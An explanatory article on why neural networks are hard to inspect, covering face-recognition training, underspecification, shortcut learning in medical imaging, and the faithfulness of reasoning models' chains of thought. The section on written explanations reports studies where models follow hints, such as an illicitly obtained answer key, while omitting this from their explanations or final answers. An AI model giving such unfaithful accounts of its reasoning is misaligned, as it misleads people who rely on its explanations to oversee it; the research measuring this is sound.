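# Neural networks as black boxes: why the basis of an output is hard to inspect

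## How weighted layers turn a photograph into an answer

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a name or a score, through successive layers of arithmetic. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers, called weights, and passes the results to the next layer. An automatic procedure called training sets the weights by adjusting them over many examples until the outputs are mostly right. Such networks are used to compare faces at borders, unlock phones, read medical scans and generate chatbot replies.

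People often call such a network a black box, a term from electrical engineering for a unit whose inputs and outputs an observer can see but whose workings the observer cannot. This creates a practical difficulty for the person who has to act on an output. Suppose a police officer submits a still from a security camera and gets back a name from a collection of custody photographs, with a score beside it. The match may rest on the shape of the face, or on something around it, such as a wall that appears behind the same person in other photographs. A feature is any property of the input that could affect the output, so the face shape and the wall are both features. The basis of an output is the set of features that would have changed it if they had been different. The officer cannot tell the basis of the match from the name or the score. Whether anyone else could find it out depends on how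 the network gets from the photograph to the score, which it does by repeating fairly simple arithmetic an enormous number of times.

### Pixels and layers

A digital colour photograph is a list of numbers. Each pixel has three, for the strength of red, green and blue, usually on a scale from 0 to 255. Face recognition networks mostly work on small pictures. In *ArcFace*, which introduced one of the most widely used training methods in the field, Deng, Guo and colleagues (2018) located five points on each face, used them to bring the faces into a standard position, and cut out a square of 112 by 112 pixels, which makes 112 × 112 × 3 = 37,632 numbers. *Quantifying Training Membership Information in the Hyperspherical Embedding Geometry of Face Recognition* (2026) still uses the same crop and the same five points. Developers usually rescale the numbers first. In *FaceLiVT* (2025), which describes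 a face recognition network for mobile phones, they run from −1 to 1.

The crop already limits what can affect the result. Face networks have moved towards tighter crops over the years, according to *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (Kim, Jain and Liu, 2025), so less of the scene around the head now reaches the first layer. Some of it usually still does, because a square crop around an oval face has space in the corners.

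Call the list of input numbers x. A layer turns it into a new list, h, by the formula

h = ReLU(Wx + c)

Here W is a table of weights with one row for each entry of h. To compute an entry of h, the computer multiplies each entry of x by the corresponding weight in that row, adds up the products, and adds a constant from the list c. ReLU, short for "rectified linear unit", then replaces the result with zero if it is negative, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Each entry of h is called a hidden unit because it lies between the input and the output, and its value for a given input is its activation. A weight sets how strongly one value influences another. After training, the weights stay the same for every photograph, while the activations change with each one.

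Deep networks repeat this step. The textbook chapter *Feedforward Neural Networks* writes the whole network as one function inside another, f(x) = fₙ(…f₂(f₁(x))), where each f is a layer and n is the number of layers. The first layer receives the pixels, and every later one receives only the activations of the layer before it. The last layer's output can be a single number for a yes-or-no question. For a choice among many classes, it is one number per class, and a formula called the softmax converts these numbers into positive shares that add up to 1.

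Without the ReLU, a stack of layers could compute nothing that a single layer could not. The lecture slides *Multilayer Perceptrons (MLP)* (Cinar and Gaussier, 2020) write out a two-layer network with the ReLU left out, which multiplies the input by one table of weights and then by another. Those two multiplications are equivalent to one multiplication by a single combined table. A hundred layers would likewise reduce to one weighted sum, in which each pixel's contribution does not depend on the other pixels. Because the ReLU holds a unit at zero over part of its range, the effect of one input can depend on the values of others.

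Networks for photographs modify the basic layer to reduce the number of weights. With 37,632 inputs and a thousand hidden units, a full table W would need 37.6 million weights in the first layer alone. Convolutional networks instead connect each hidden unit to a small square of pixels, often 3 by 3, and use the same set of weights at every position. For a 3 by 3 square in three colours, that set has 27 weights. Vision transformers are the other common design. *LVFace* (You, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes one built at ByteDance. It cuts the face into patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers with a shared table of weights, and then mixes the lists from different patches in proportions that it computes separately for each photograph. Both designs produce the answer through multiplications by trained weights, additions, and simple non-linear steps such as the ReLU.

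### A network small enough to check by hand

A toy example with two inputs and three hidden units shows how all this fits together, and how different rules can hide behind the same answers. The job is to decide whether a photograph shows a certain person. The input f is 1 if the person's face is present and 0 if it is not. The input g is 1 if the background is the one the person usually appears against, say the wall of their office, and 0 for any other background. The hidden units are

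h1 = ReLU(f + g)

h2 = ReLU(f − g + 1)

h3 = ReLU(1 − f − g)

In the notation of the layer formula, x is the pair (f, g), the rows of W are (1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, −1), and c is (0, 1, 1). The activation of h1 is the number of features present. The activation of h3 is 1 when both features are missing and 0 otherwise. The activation of h2 is harder to put into words. It is 2 for the face alone, 0 for the background alone, and 1 when both are present or both are absent.

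The same hidden units can feed three different output rules. An output of 1 means "this is the person" and 0 means "this is not".

A = 0.5h1 + 0.5h2 − 0.5

B = 0.5h1 − 0.5h2 + 0.5

C = 1 − h3

For a stranger in front of the usual background, f = 0 and g = 1. Then h1 = ReLU(1) = 1, h2 = ReLU(0) = 0 and h3 = ReLU(0) = 0. Rule A gives 0.5 + 0 − 0.5 = 0, which is correct. Rule B gives 0.5 − 0 + 0.5 = 1 and rule C gives 1 − 0 = 1, both false matches. The same calculation gives the outputs for the other three combinations of f and g.

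| Photograph | f | g | h1 | h2 | h3 | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger, other background | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The person, other background | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Stranger, usual background | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The person, usual background | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Column A is identical to column f, and column B to column g. With inputs of 0 or 1, the sums inside h1 and h2 are never negative, so the ReLU doesn't change them and A becomes 0.5(f + g) + 0.5(f − g + 1) − 0.5, which is f. The same substitution turns B into g. Rule C outputs 1 if at least one feature is present, and it needs the ReLU when both face and background are. In that case the sum inside h3 is −1, and the ReLU raises it to 0, so C is 1 instead of 2.

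All three rules agree in the top and bottom rows, where f = g. Someone who tested the network only with photographs of the person in the office and of strangers elsewhere would get the same correct outputs from all three, even though the bases for those outputs differ. For the person in the office, A and B both output 1, but A would drop to 0 if a stranger took the person's place, while B would drop to 0 if the person moved to another room. The photograph of a stranger in front of the usual background separates A from the other two. B and C differ only on the photograph of the person somewhere else.

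A and B are also very close as sets of numbers. They use the same two hidden units with weights of the same size. Recognising the face differs from recognising the wall only in the signs in front of 0.5h2 and the constant.

### How training sets the weights

A human designer chose the toy network's weights to make the example come out neatly, but a real network's weights start out random. The training procedure in You and colleagues, for example, draws them from a narrow range around zero. At that point the outputs have no useful relation to the photographs. Training then repeats one step many times. The computer runs an example through the network and compares the output with the right answer. For every weight, it works out whether a small increase would make the error larger or smaller, then moves the weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

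The toy network can illustrate one such step. The hidden units stay as they are, and the output is v1h1 + v2h2 + v3h3 + b, where the three weights and the constant b all start at zero. The example is a photograph of the person in front of the usual background, for which the right answer is 1 and the activations are 2, 1 and 0. The output is 0, so the squared error is (0 − 1)² = 1. The error changes with each weight at a rate of 2 × (output − right answer) × the activation that the weight multiplies. This gives −4 for v1, −2 for v2, 0 for v3 and −2 for b. Subtracting a tenth of its rate from each number makes v1 = 0.4, v2 = 0.2, v3 = 0 and b = 0.2. The same photograph now produces 0.8 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.2, and the squared error falls from 1 to 0.04.

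A network with many layers needs a longer calculation of the same kind. An algorithm called backpropagation starts from the error at the output and works backwards, one layer at a time, to find how quickly the error changes as each weight changes.

In this step, the computer used only the activations, the output and the right answer, with no reference to faces or walls. The activation of h1 was 2 because both features were present, but the procedure did not need that fact and could not credit one feature over the other. If the weights had already been those of A, B or C, the error on this photograph would have been zero and no weight would have changed. This is part of the reason training can leave a network dependent on a background cue, which is information outside the face that helps to predict the right answer.

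Real training happens on a much larger scale. Deng and colleagues used 5.8 million photographs of about 85,000 people for their main experiments. They processed 512 photographs at each of 180,000 steps, so photographs passed through the network about 92 million times in total, or about 16 times each. People supply only the layout of the network, the formula for the error, the selection of photographs, and the labels that say which photographs show the same person. Even the labels are partly machine-made, because the largest collections come from the public internet, and Kim and colleagues point out that the people who compile them often assign identities by automatic clustering instead of checking each picture, so some errors remain.

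In early automated face recognition systems, which go back to Takeo Kanade's of 1973, engineers decided what the computer should measure, such as the distances between landmarks on the face. Later systems used hand-made descriptions of local texture. These systems made more mistakes than trained networks, but people could consult a list of measurements to see what a match could rest on. A trained network comes with no such list. Its training method is not specific to faces, either. *Verification and Identification in ECG biometric on large-scale* (2026) applies the ArcFace method to recordings of heartbeats in order to tell people apart. The error formula is the same, and training finds whatever in a heartbeat distinguishes one person from another, as it does with photographs.

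### From photograph to match

A network that outputs one number per person would be of little use to the police, since it could only identify people in its training collection. Developers of face matchers therefore train a network to identify those people, then remove the part that outputs the numbers.

During training, the network turns each photograph into a list of numbers, 512 of them in ArcFace, and this list is the embedding. It helps to picture an embedding as an arrow in a space with 512 dimensions. A final layer holds one further arrow for every person in the training collection, made of weights, which acts as a kind of centre for that person's photographs. The method shrinks or stretches all arrows to a fixed length, so that only the angles between them matter. The error for a photograph of a given person is then

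−log [ e^(s·cos(θ + m)) / ( e^(s·cos(θ + m)) + Σ e^(s·cos θⱼ) ) ]

where θ is the angle between the embedding and the right person's arrow, the θⱼ are the angles to everybody else's, and the sum runs over all those other people. The fraction is the softmax share that goes to the right person, and the error is small when the share is close to 1. The number s is a scaling factor, for which Deng and colleagues chose 64.

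The formula's distinctive part is m, a margin of 0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees, which makes the training task artificially hard. In the reported training runs, the angle to the right person's arrow started at around 90 degrees, as expected from random weights, and ended at around 30. The cosine of 30 degrees is 0.87, but adding the margin changes the angle to 59 degrees, whose cosine is 0.52. This keeps the error larger, so training continues to pull the photographs of one person together and away from those of others. Any property of the pictures that achieves this reduces the error, because the formula has no term for whether the property belongs to the face.

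Once training is over, the developers discard the final layer with its 85,000 arrows and keep the part that produces embeddings. This part accepts any face, including those of people who were never in the collection. To compare two photographs, the computer runs both through the network and calculates the cosine similarity of the two embeddings, a and b:

cos θ = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The numerator is the sum of the products of corresponding entries, and the denominator is the product of the two lengths. A similarity of 1 means that two embeddings have the same direction. In two dimensions, the embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3) have similarity (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, so they point in almost the same direction. For (3, 4) and (4, −3), the sum is 12 − 12 = 0, so the embeddings are at a right angle.

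The similarity is a matter of degree, so a yes-or-no answer requires a threshold above which a pair counts as a match. Someone has to choose that threshold, normally by testing the network on pairs whose identities they know and deciding what rate of false matches they will accept. On IJB-C, a public test with pictures and video of 3,531 people, You and colleagues report that their strongest network accepted 97.25% of the pairs that showed the same person when the threshold let through one in 100,000 of the pairs that showed different people. Loosening the threshold to let through one in 10,000 of the different-person pairs raised the first figure to 98.06%, although the photographs, embeddings and similarities were unchanged.

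The system can use the comparison for verification or identification. In verification, as at a passport gate, it compares one photograph with another to check a claimed identity. In identification, which is the officer's case, it compares one photograph with a whole gallery and ranks the entries by similarity. The gallery usually consists of stored embeddings, which are compact and quick to compare, though Kim and colleagues note that some operators also keep the photographs so that a person can look at the candidates. If the wanted person may not be in the gallery, the system needs a threshold here too, because some entry will always rank first.

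The comparison itself can be fully inspected. It consists of 512 multiplications and a sum, so a person could work out by hand which entries of the embeddings contributed most to a high similarity. But the entries are unlabeled, and nobody chose what each one responds to. Entry 207, for example, does not stand for a feature such as the width of the nose. Kim and colleagues describe how such networks merge all visible cues, including scars, expressions and signs of age, into one list. They call the result "highly discriminative but opaque" because it is hard to separate which attributes contribute to a match.

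The toy network was easy to trace because it received f and g as inputs, already separated and labelled. A face matcher receives 37,632 pixel values, and none of them is f. When the same person turns towards a window, almost all the pixel values change, but f stays at 1. Many of the values barely change if another person of similar colouring sits in the same chair, yet f goes from 1 to 0. The layers have to combine pixel values into something that behaves like f, and they may also compute something that behaves like g, or a mixture of the two. Training does not mark where in the network any of this happens, or assign it to a unit of its own.

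### Closed boxes and open ones

The expression "black box" covers two different situations, and they call for different remedies.

One obstacle to inspection is closed access. For example, when a company keeps the weights of its face matcher on its own computers, a police force using it can see only the photograph it sends in and the list of candidates that comes back. Even the system's general structure may be uncertain, since commercial and government suppliers can combine several networks into one product, as Kim and colleagues mention. Restricting access is a business decision that a contract, a regulator or a court could reverse.

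The other situation is a network that is open but not understood. Someone can have the file, print every weight and record every activation for a given photograph, and still be unable to say which features the output depended on, because a weight does not show what the units it connects respond to. A court order would not solve this problem. The toy network is both open and understood, but only because its inputs were named and there were few enough numbers to try every case.

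Real networks are much larger. Their size is usually measured by the number of parameters, which are the weights together with constants such as those in c. Kim and colleagues count 65.15 million parameters in an IResNet101, a convolutional network of a type that many face matchers use. At four bytes per parameter, that count is consistent with the 250-megabyte file that Deng and colleagues report for their hundred-layer network. Their computer took 15.4 milliseconds to turn one face into an embedding with that network. Researchers still use networks of this family. For example, *Quantifying Training Membership Information in the Hyperspherical Embedding Geometry of Face Recognition* trains three sizes of IResNet, the largest with about a hundred layers.

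Language models are larger by several orders of magnitude. *Kimi K3*, Moonshot AI's published description of a model that handles both text and images, gives 2.8 trillion parameters, about 43,000 times as many as the face network has, in 93 layers. The model splits its input into tokens, which are short stretches of text or parts of an image. It uses 104 billion parameters for each token, partly by selecting 16 out of 896 groups of parameters known as experts, so the weights that bear on an answer vary with the input. Lv (2026) reports in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* that the company put the weights on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, on 27 July 2026. Anyone with enough storage can therefore download them, but reading one parameter per second without a break would take about 89,000 years, compared with just over two years for the face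 network.

The same network can be a black box in different senses to different people. The engineers who built a commercial face matcher have its weights and only need to make sense of them. The officer with the name and the score would have to obtain the weights first.

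## What the answer, the score and the accuracy figure leave out

Without the weights, the officer has only what the system returns and what its supplier publishes, which in practice means a name, a similarity score and an accuracy figure from a public test. A doctor who runs a scan through a diagnostic network gets much the same, with a disease in place of the name, and people who question a language model often get a written explanation as well. The officer knows whom to investigate and roughly how often such names are wrong, but none of this information identifies the features on which this match depended.

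### The name and the score

The name is the least informative of the three, because any rule that ranks this gallery photograph first produces the same name. In the toy network, rules A, B and C gave the same answer for the person in the office, although A used the face, B used the wall, and C used either one.

A score shows how far a pair of images lies from the threshold, but not what a match is based on, because a cosine similarity is a sum of products and many different sets of products have the same sum. Suppose that an embedding had only two entries, and that the first responded to the face and the second to the wall. (Nobody can assume that a real embedding separates them so conveniently.) The still from the security camera has the embedding (0.6, 0.8). One gallery photograph has (1, 0), so its similarity to the still is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.6. Another has (−0.28, 0.96), so its similarity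 is 0.6 × (−0.28) + 0.8 × 0.96 = 0.6. All three embeddings have length 1, so no division is necessary. With a threshold of 0.5, both photographs count as matches by the same margin of 0.1. But the face entry supplies the whole similarity for the first photograph, while for the second it counts slightly against the match and the wall entry makes up the difference.

Medical networks usually present their scores as probabilities, which seem to have a clearer meaning. The scores are calibrated if, for example, 80% of the patients who receive a score of 0.8 have the disease. Calibration is a property of a group of cases, and scores can be calibrated whatever features they are based on. A rule based on the wall behind a person would be well calibrated as long as people stayed in front of their usual walls.

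In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained ten networks to detect diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, from eye scans. The networks differed only in the random numbers that started the last stage of training. For two of them, the researchers compared scores with actual diagnoses, separately for each type of camera. The two networks were calibrated almost identically on the four camera types in the training data, but their calibration differed markedly on a fifth type that was not in that data. A doctor using the new camera could therefore have received the same score from both networks even though it indicated a different risk in each case.

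### What accuracy can separate

The two eye networks also had similar accuracy on ordinary test images, so the accuracy figure did not reveal the problem either. This is because developers normally measure accuracy on a random part of their collection that they set aside before training. The network cannot have memorised these pictures, because it was not trained on them. But they come from the same sources as the training pictures, so any link between faces and walls in the collection also appears in the test.

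Suppose the toy network is tested on 1,000 photographs. In 490 the person is in the office, in 490 a stranger is somewhere else, in ten a stranger is in the office, and in ten the person is somewhere else. Rule A gets all 1,000 right and rule C gets 990. Rule B, which uses only the wall, still gets 980, so a network could reach 98% accuracy without using the face at all.

D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many different networks that do about equally well on such a test. More formally, the expected error of a network f on data from the training source is

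R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

where X is an input, Y the right answer, ℓ a measure of how far the output f(X) is from Y, and E the average over the source. Training looks for a network with a small R. If a whole set of networks has a nearly minimal R, and they would behave differently on other data, the procedure has no basis for choosing among them. Incidental matters such as the random starting weights then decide which one comes out.

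The same thing happens with far simpler models. Early in an epidemic, the number of infected people grows at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the rate of transmission and D is how long a person stays infectious. A β of 0.4 per day with a D of 5 days gives a growth rate of 0.2 per day, and so does a β of 0.3 with a D of 10 days. Early case counts determine only this growth rate, so both pairs fit them equally well. In a simulation by D'Amour and colleagues, pairs that fitted the early counts identically predicted peaks that differed by orders of magnitude.

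The researchers trained 50 networks of a standard convolutional type, ResNet-50, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The training runs differed only in the random seed, the number from which a computer generates its random choices. On the usual test, accuracy averaged 75.9% with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points, so the networks looked interchangeable by that measure. When the researchers pixelated the same test pictures, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A network's accuracy on the usual test did not reliably predict its accuracy on the pixelated pictures.

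Even on the usual test, two of these networks disagreed on 16% of the pictures on average. They disagreed on 50.9% of the pictures in ObjectNet, a collection that shows everyday objects in unusual settings and positions, compared with 24.5% of ordinary pictures of the same kinds of object. Some of this disagreement arose because the networks were often wrong on ObjectNet, where accuracy was only 25.9%, and there are many possible wrong answers. A larger network that had first trained on a much bigger collection reached 52.0% accuracy on ObjectNet, but disagreement was still 25.3%.

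These results show that the 50 networks computed different things, but not which features each relied on. In the same study, the researchers came closer to identifying such features by training 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, to rate how similar two sentences are. They checked whether each version rated a sentence such as "a doctor is walking" as more similar to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", and compared the results for many professions with the actual share of women in each. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the versions. Some versions thus depended on gender stereotypes far more than others, although all agreed with human ratings of similarity about equally well, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90.

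Underspecification is different from a conflict between high test accuracy and the intended rule. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin cancer network that relied heavily on surgical ink, because doctors had drawn around the lesions they thought cancerous. The ink carried real information about the diagnosis in those images, possibly including things the doctor knew that the picture did not show. A network that ignored the ink would have scored worse, so every well-trained network should have had the same defect. With an underspecified procedure, a network that relies on the face and one that relies on the wall can score equally well, and retraining with a new seed may produce one instead of the other.

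### Why training often settles on a shortcut

Experiments suggest that training systematically favours some features over others, even when the resulting networks would be equally accurate. The favoured feature may be a shortcut, meaning one that predicts the answer in the available data but that the developers did not intend the network to use. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gathers many examples. For instance, image networks recognise cows well on grassland but often miss them on a beach.

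Geirhos and colleagues give a demonstration using drawings of stars and moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A network could tell them apart in at least three ways: by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. A plain three-layer network learned to use location. It did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but no better than guessing once the researchers moved the objects. Geirhos and colleagues point out that a convolutional network's design would have prevented it from taking this shortcut. A network's design therefore rules out some shortcuts but leaves others open.

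This happens partly because training rewards any feature that can tell the classes apart. If location always gives the right answer, training does not push the network to learn shape as well. More data does not necessarily help, because if cows stand on grass in most photographs, a million more from the same sources will repeat the pattern.

This does not explain why a network would favour a background cue that is less reliable than the intended feature. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates two properties that earlier work had often treated as one: a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the right answer, and its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. A wall that fills half the picture is more available than the shape of a nose, even if the nose is more predictive of identity.

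To vary the two properties independently, they built artificial inputs of 100 numbers from a core feature, z₁, and a shortcut feature, z₂:

x = a₁z₁w₁ + a₂z₂w₂

Here w₁ and w₂ are random directions in the space of inputs, and a₁ and a₂ set how strongly each feature appears. The sign of the core feature matched the right answer in 90% of cases. For comparison, the researchers computed the best possible classifier for the same data, which weighs each feature by how well it predicts the answer. When the two features were equally predictive, the networks relied more on the stronger one. When the shortcut was strong enough, they relied on it more than on the core feature, even when it was less predictive. This bias was larger in deeper networks.

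Purely linear networks had almost none of this bias, but adding a single layer of ReLU units produced it. The non-linear step that lets a network compute more than a weighted sum also makes it favour features that are easy to extract. Hermann and colleagues support this finding with a mathematical analysis of very wide networks with one hidden layer. Let a be how strongly a feature appears, and let μ be its average size in its correct direction, in units of its standard deviation. A predictivity of 90% corresponds to a μ of about 1.28, and 85% to about 1.04. In a ReLU network, the feature with the larger product a × μ has more influence on the output, so a shortcut that is right 85% of the time overtakes a core feature that is right 90% of the time once it appears about a quarter more strongly. The derivation uses several approximations, so the exact crossing point can't be assumed to hold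 for a real face matcher, but the direction of the effect agrees with the experiments.

The researchers then used Waterbirds, a collection for which other researchers had cut birds out of one set of photographs and placed them on backgrounds of land or water from another. They trained convolutional networks to classify each bird as a land bird or a water bird. The bird indicated the correct answer in 99% of the training pictures, while the researchers varied how often the background did. They tested each network on matching pictures, such as a water bird on water, and on conflicting ones, such as a water bird on land. As the background became more predictive in training, accuracy rose on the matching pictures and fell sharply on the conflicting ones. The best possible classifier's accuracy would have changed far less, because the bird always predicted the answer more reliably than the background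 did.

To find out what made the backgrounds so available, Hermann and colleagues altered them and trained new networks, at least 500 times for each type of change. Accuracy on the conflicting pictures improved when the bird took up more of the frame, and when the background had patches removed or was turned grey. The effect of the bird's size suggests that the tight crops used by modern face networks should favour the face, which fills most of the picture, but this isn't guaranteed because colour and other properties of the remaining background also matter.

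### Tanks and chest X-rays

The most popular story about a neural network learning a shortcut is probably false. In the usual version, researchers trained a network to find tanks hidden among trees, and it worked perfectly until somebody tried new photographs. The tanks had all been photographed in one kind of weather and the empty woods in another, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Versions differ on whether the tanks were photographed in sun or under clouds, and they rarely name a source. *Detecting Tanks*, a blog post about the story, quotes a version with sunny tanks from a paper that itself calls the story a legend. The LessWrong post *machine learning and unintended consequences* includes an email in which the computer scientist Edward Fredkin traces the story to his own remark. He says that about half a century earlier he heard a talk in Los Angeles on a tank-detecting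 network, and suggested afterwards that the difference between the pictures was the weather. If his memory is right, people later retold his guess as a result.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) documented a case involving chest X-rays in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They used 158,323 images from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. Their main measure was the AUC, the chance that a random image with pneumonia receives a higher score than a random image without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A network trained on images from both NIH and Mount Sinai achieved 0.931 on new images from those two places, but 0.815 on images from Indiana.

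The network's AUC on the mixed images from Mount Sinai and NIH looks suspicious even without the comparison with Indiana. The same network achieved only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's images alone and 0.733 on NIH's alone. It did better on the mixture because pneumonia was far more common in the images from Mount Sinai (34.2%) than in those from NIH (1.2%). About 91% of the images with pneumonia therefore came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of those without it came from NIH. A rule that ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image gets most comparisons right without any information about the lungs, and Zech and colleagues calculated an AUC of 0.861 for it.

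A network trained to identify which hospital a scan came from was correct for 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai ones. Geirhos and colleagues mention one possible clue, a hospital-specific metal token on the scan.

A pneumonia network may not use the hospital's identity even if an image reveals it, so Zech and colleagues tested this with artificial mixtures of patients from two hospitals. Each mixture had 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, but the hospitals' rates were equal in one mixture and very unequal in others. When the rates differed roughly tenfold, networks scored higher on new images from the same mixture than when the rates were equal, but they had no such advantage on images from Indiana. Since only the distribution of the disease had changed, this is good evidence that the networks used the hospital's identity to predict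 pneumonia.

The drop from 0.931 to 0.815 is harder to interpret. Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia, so the 95% confidence interval for the lower figure runs from 0.745 to 0.885. People labelled the Indiana images by hand, while software derived the labels for the other two sites from radiologists' reports. Mount Sinai's patients were also more than 13 years older on average than the others. Networks trained at a single hospital performed about as well in Indiana as at their own hospital, and the researchers found a significant loss in only three of their five comparisons.

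The scores carried over from one hospital to another even less well than the rankings did. A calibration slope measures how fast the real frequency of a disease rises relative to the score, and ideally it is 1. Across the combinations of training and test hospitals, it ranged from 0.047 to 10.4. With a slope of 0.047, a large difference in score corresponds to almost no difference in risk.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, examined recent networks that had seemed to detect COVID-19 accurately in chest X-rays. They found that these networks relied on confounding factors instead of signs of the disease and failed in new hospitals. They also warned that a good result at an outside hospital is not enough to show that a network relies on signs of the disease, because the same shortcut may be present there too.

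How common such shortcuts are depends on who assembled the images. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes networks that each test for one suspected shortcut, such as the sharpness of the image. If one of these networks can separate the images labelled positive for COVID-19 from the rest, the collection contains that shortcut. The method found shortcuts in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an early public collection assembled by computer scientists, and none in three collections assembled by medical professionals. That result covers only the shortcuts the researchers thought to test for. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) lists others, including the patient's position and text printed on the image, and cautions that more data does not necessarily remove them.

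More recent work finds shortcuts within the medical content itself. *RoentMod* (2026) introduces a tool that adds a chosen disease to a real chest X-ray without changing the rest of the anatomy. Radiologists judged 93% of the edited images realistic and found the requested disease in 89–99% of them. Tests with these images showed that networks trained to recognise several diseases at once used signs of one disease as evidence for another. The same was true of foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad data for many later uses. A doctor could easily miss this kind of shortcut because the network would be responding to a real disease, but not the one it reports. Adding the edited images to the training data removed the shortcut.

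### Written explanations

A language model, unlike a face matcher, can give a reason for its answer in plain words. Many current systems are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. These steps may not show how the model reached its answer. The model produces an explanation in the same way as the answer, through multiplications by its weights, and nothing in that process compares the text with the features that the answer depended on. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it names the factors that influenced the output.

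Faithfulness is hard to check because the true basis of an answer is usually unknown. Experimenters can get around this by supplying a likely basis themselves. They ask a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful explanation should acknowledge it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, applied this method to 12 reasoning models with publicly available weights, using 498 multiple-choice questions from two standard collections. Of the six kinds of hint, one cited a Stanford professor's opinion and another claimed that the model had chosen the same option in an earlier conversation. Five kinds consisted of added text. The sixth only changed the order of the options, and Young left it out of the main analysis.

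In 10,276 cases, a model switched to the wrong answer suggested by a text hint. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged that the chain of thought had openly relied on the hint in 69.7% of these cases. By this standard, most of the explanations were faithful, but the rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The number of active parameters was a poor predictor of the rate. Each question ran only once with a given hint and once without, so some switches may have had other causes. In those cases, an explanation that didn't mention the hint would have been accurate.

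These percentages depend heavily on what counts as an acknowledgement. A companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026), applied two further methods to the same 10,276 cases. A search for telltale phrases gave an overall rate of 74.4%. Having a panel of three language models judge the cases without such a phrase raised the rate to 82.6%. The gap between this combined method's rates and Claude Sonnet 4's varied greatly with the type of hint.

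| Hint | Cases | Faithful according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Faithful according to phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| An expert's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's data tags | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The answer that an automatic grader expects | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer key obtained without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

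The professor's opinion shows the problem most clearly. A chain of thought may mention the professor and then argue for the answer on other grounds. The phrase search counts this as faithful, while Claude Sonnet 4 had to decide whether the argument depended on the professor. In 883 of these cases, only the combined method found the explanation faithful, and in two, only Claude Sonnet 4 did. The methods also ranked the models differently, with Qwen3.5-27B first out of 12 by the combined method and seventh according to Claude Sonnet 4. Young had no human judgements to show which method was more accurate, and argues that rates from studies with different methods cannot be meaningfully compared.

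Whether a model acknowledges a hint may also depend on what the hint suggests about the model's conduct. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers with 445 logic puzzles, in which the model DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. An explanation could therefore be reliable about one kind of influence and almost useless for another.

The recipient may not see the chain of thought, since many products display only the final answer or a summary. Young therefore searched the two parts separately for words connected with the hint. On average, these words appeared in about 87.5% of the chains of thought and 28.6% of the final answers. Young takes this to mean that the models suppress the acknowledgement, but a word count cannot distinguish suppression from brevity, because a final answer is often just a short justification of the chosen option. Either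 way, someone who reads only the final answer can miss the hint's influence. For GPT-OSS-120B, a model that OpenAI released with open weights, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%, so a reader of its final answers alone would have seen no mention of the hints that had changed them.

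## Face recognition that can work from the background

It takes experiments to find out whether a face matcher relies on the face or on the wall behind it. Some test whether the background could identify the people in a collection of photographs, and others test whether a particular network uses it. The two questions are easy to confuse, and Zech and colleagues needed separate experiments to answer them in the case of hospitals and pneumonia. For faces, researchers first tested whether the background could identify people.

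### Recognising people from a patch of wall

Researchers compare face recognition methods on public collections of photographs. Shamir (2008), in *Evaluation of Face Datasets as Tools for Assessing the Performance*, examined six collections that were common at the time. He cut a small rectangle showing neither face nor hair from each photograph and tried to identify the person from that rectangle alone.

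Shamir's program was not a neural network. It described each rectangle with 2,633 numbers, computed with fixed formulas for properties such as texture, contrast and edges. It gave the most weight to the numbers that best separated people in the training pictures, then chose the person whose training rectangles were most similar to the test rectangle. For most of the collections, Shamir trained on 80% of each person's pictures, tested on the rest, and averaged the results of 50 random splits.

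| Collection | People | Rectangle in pixels | Correct by chance | Correct from the rectangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORL | 40 | 20 × 20, bottom right | 2.5% | 78.8% |
| JAFFE | 10 | 25 × 200, top left | 10% | 94% |
| Indian Face Dataset, women | 22 | 42 × 80, top left | 4.5% | 73% |
| Indian Face Dataset, men | 39 | 42 × 80, top left | 2.6% | 58% |
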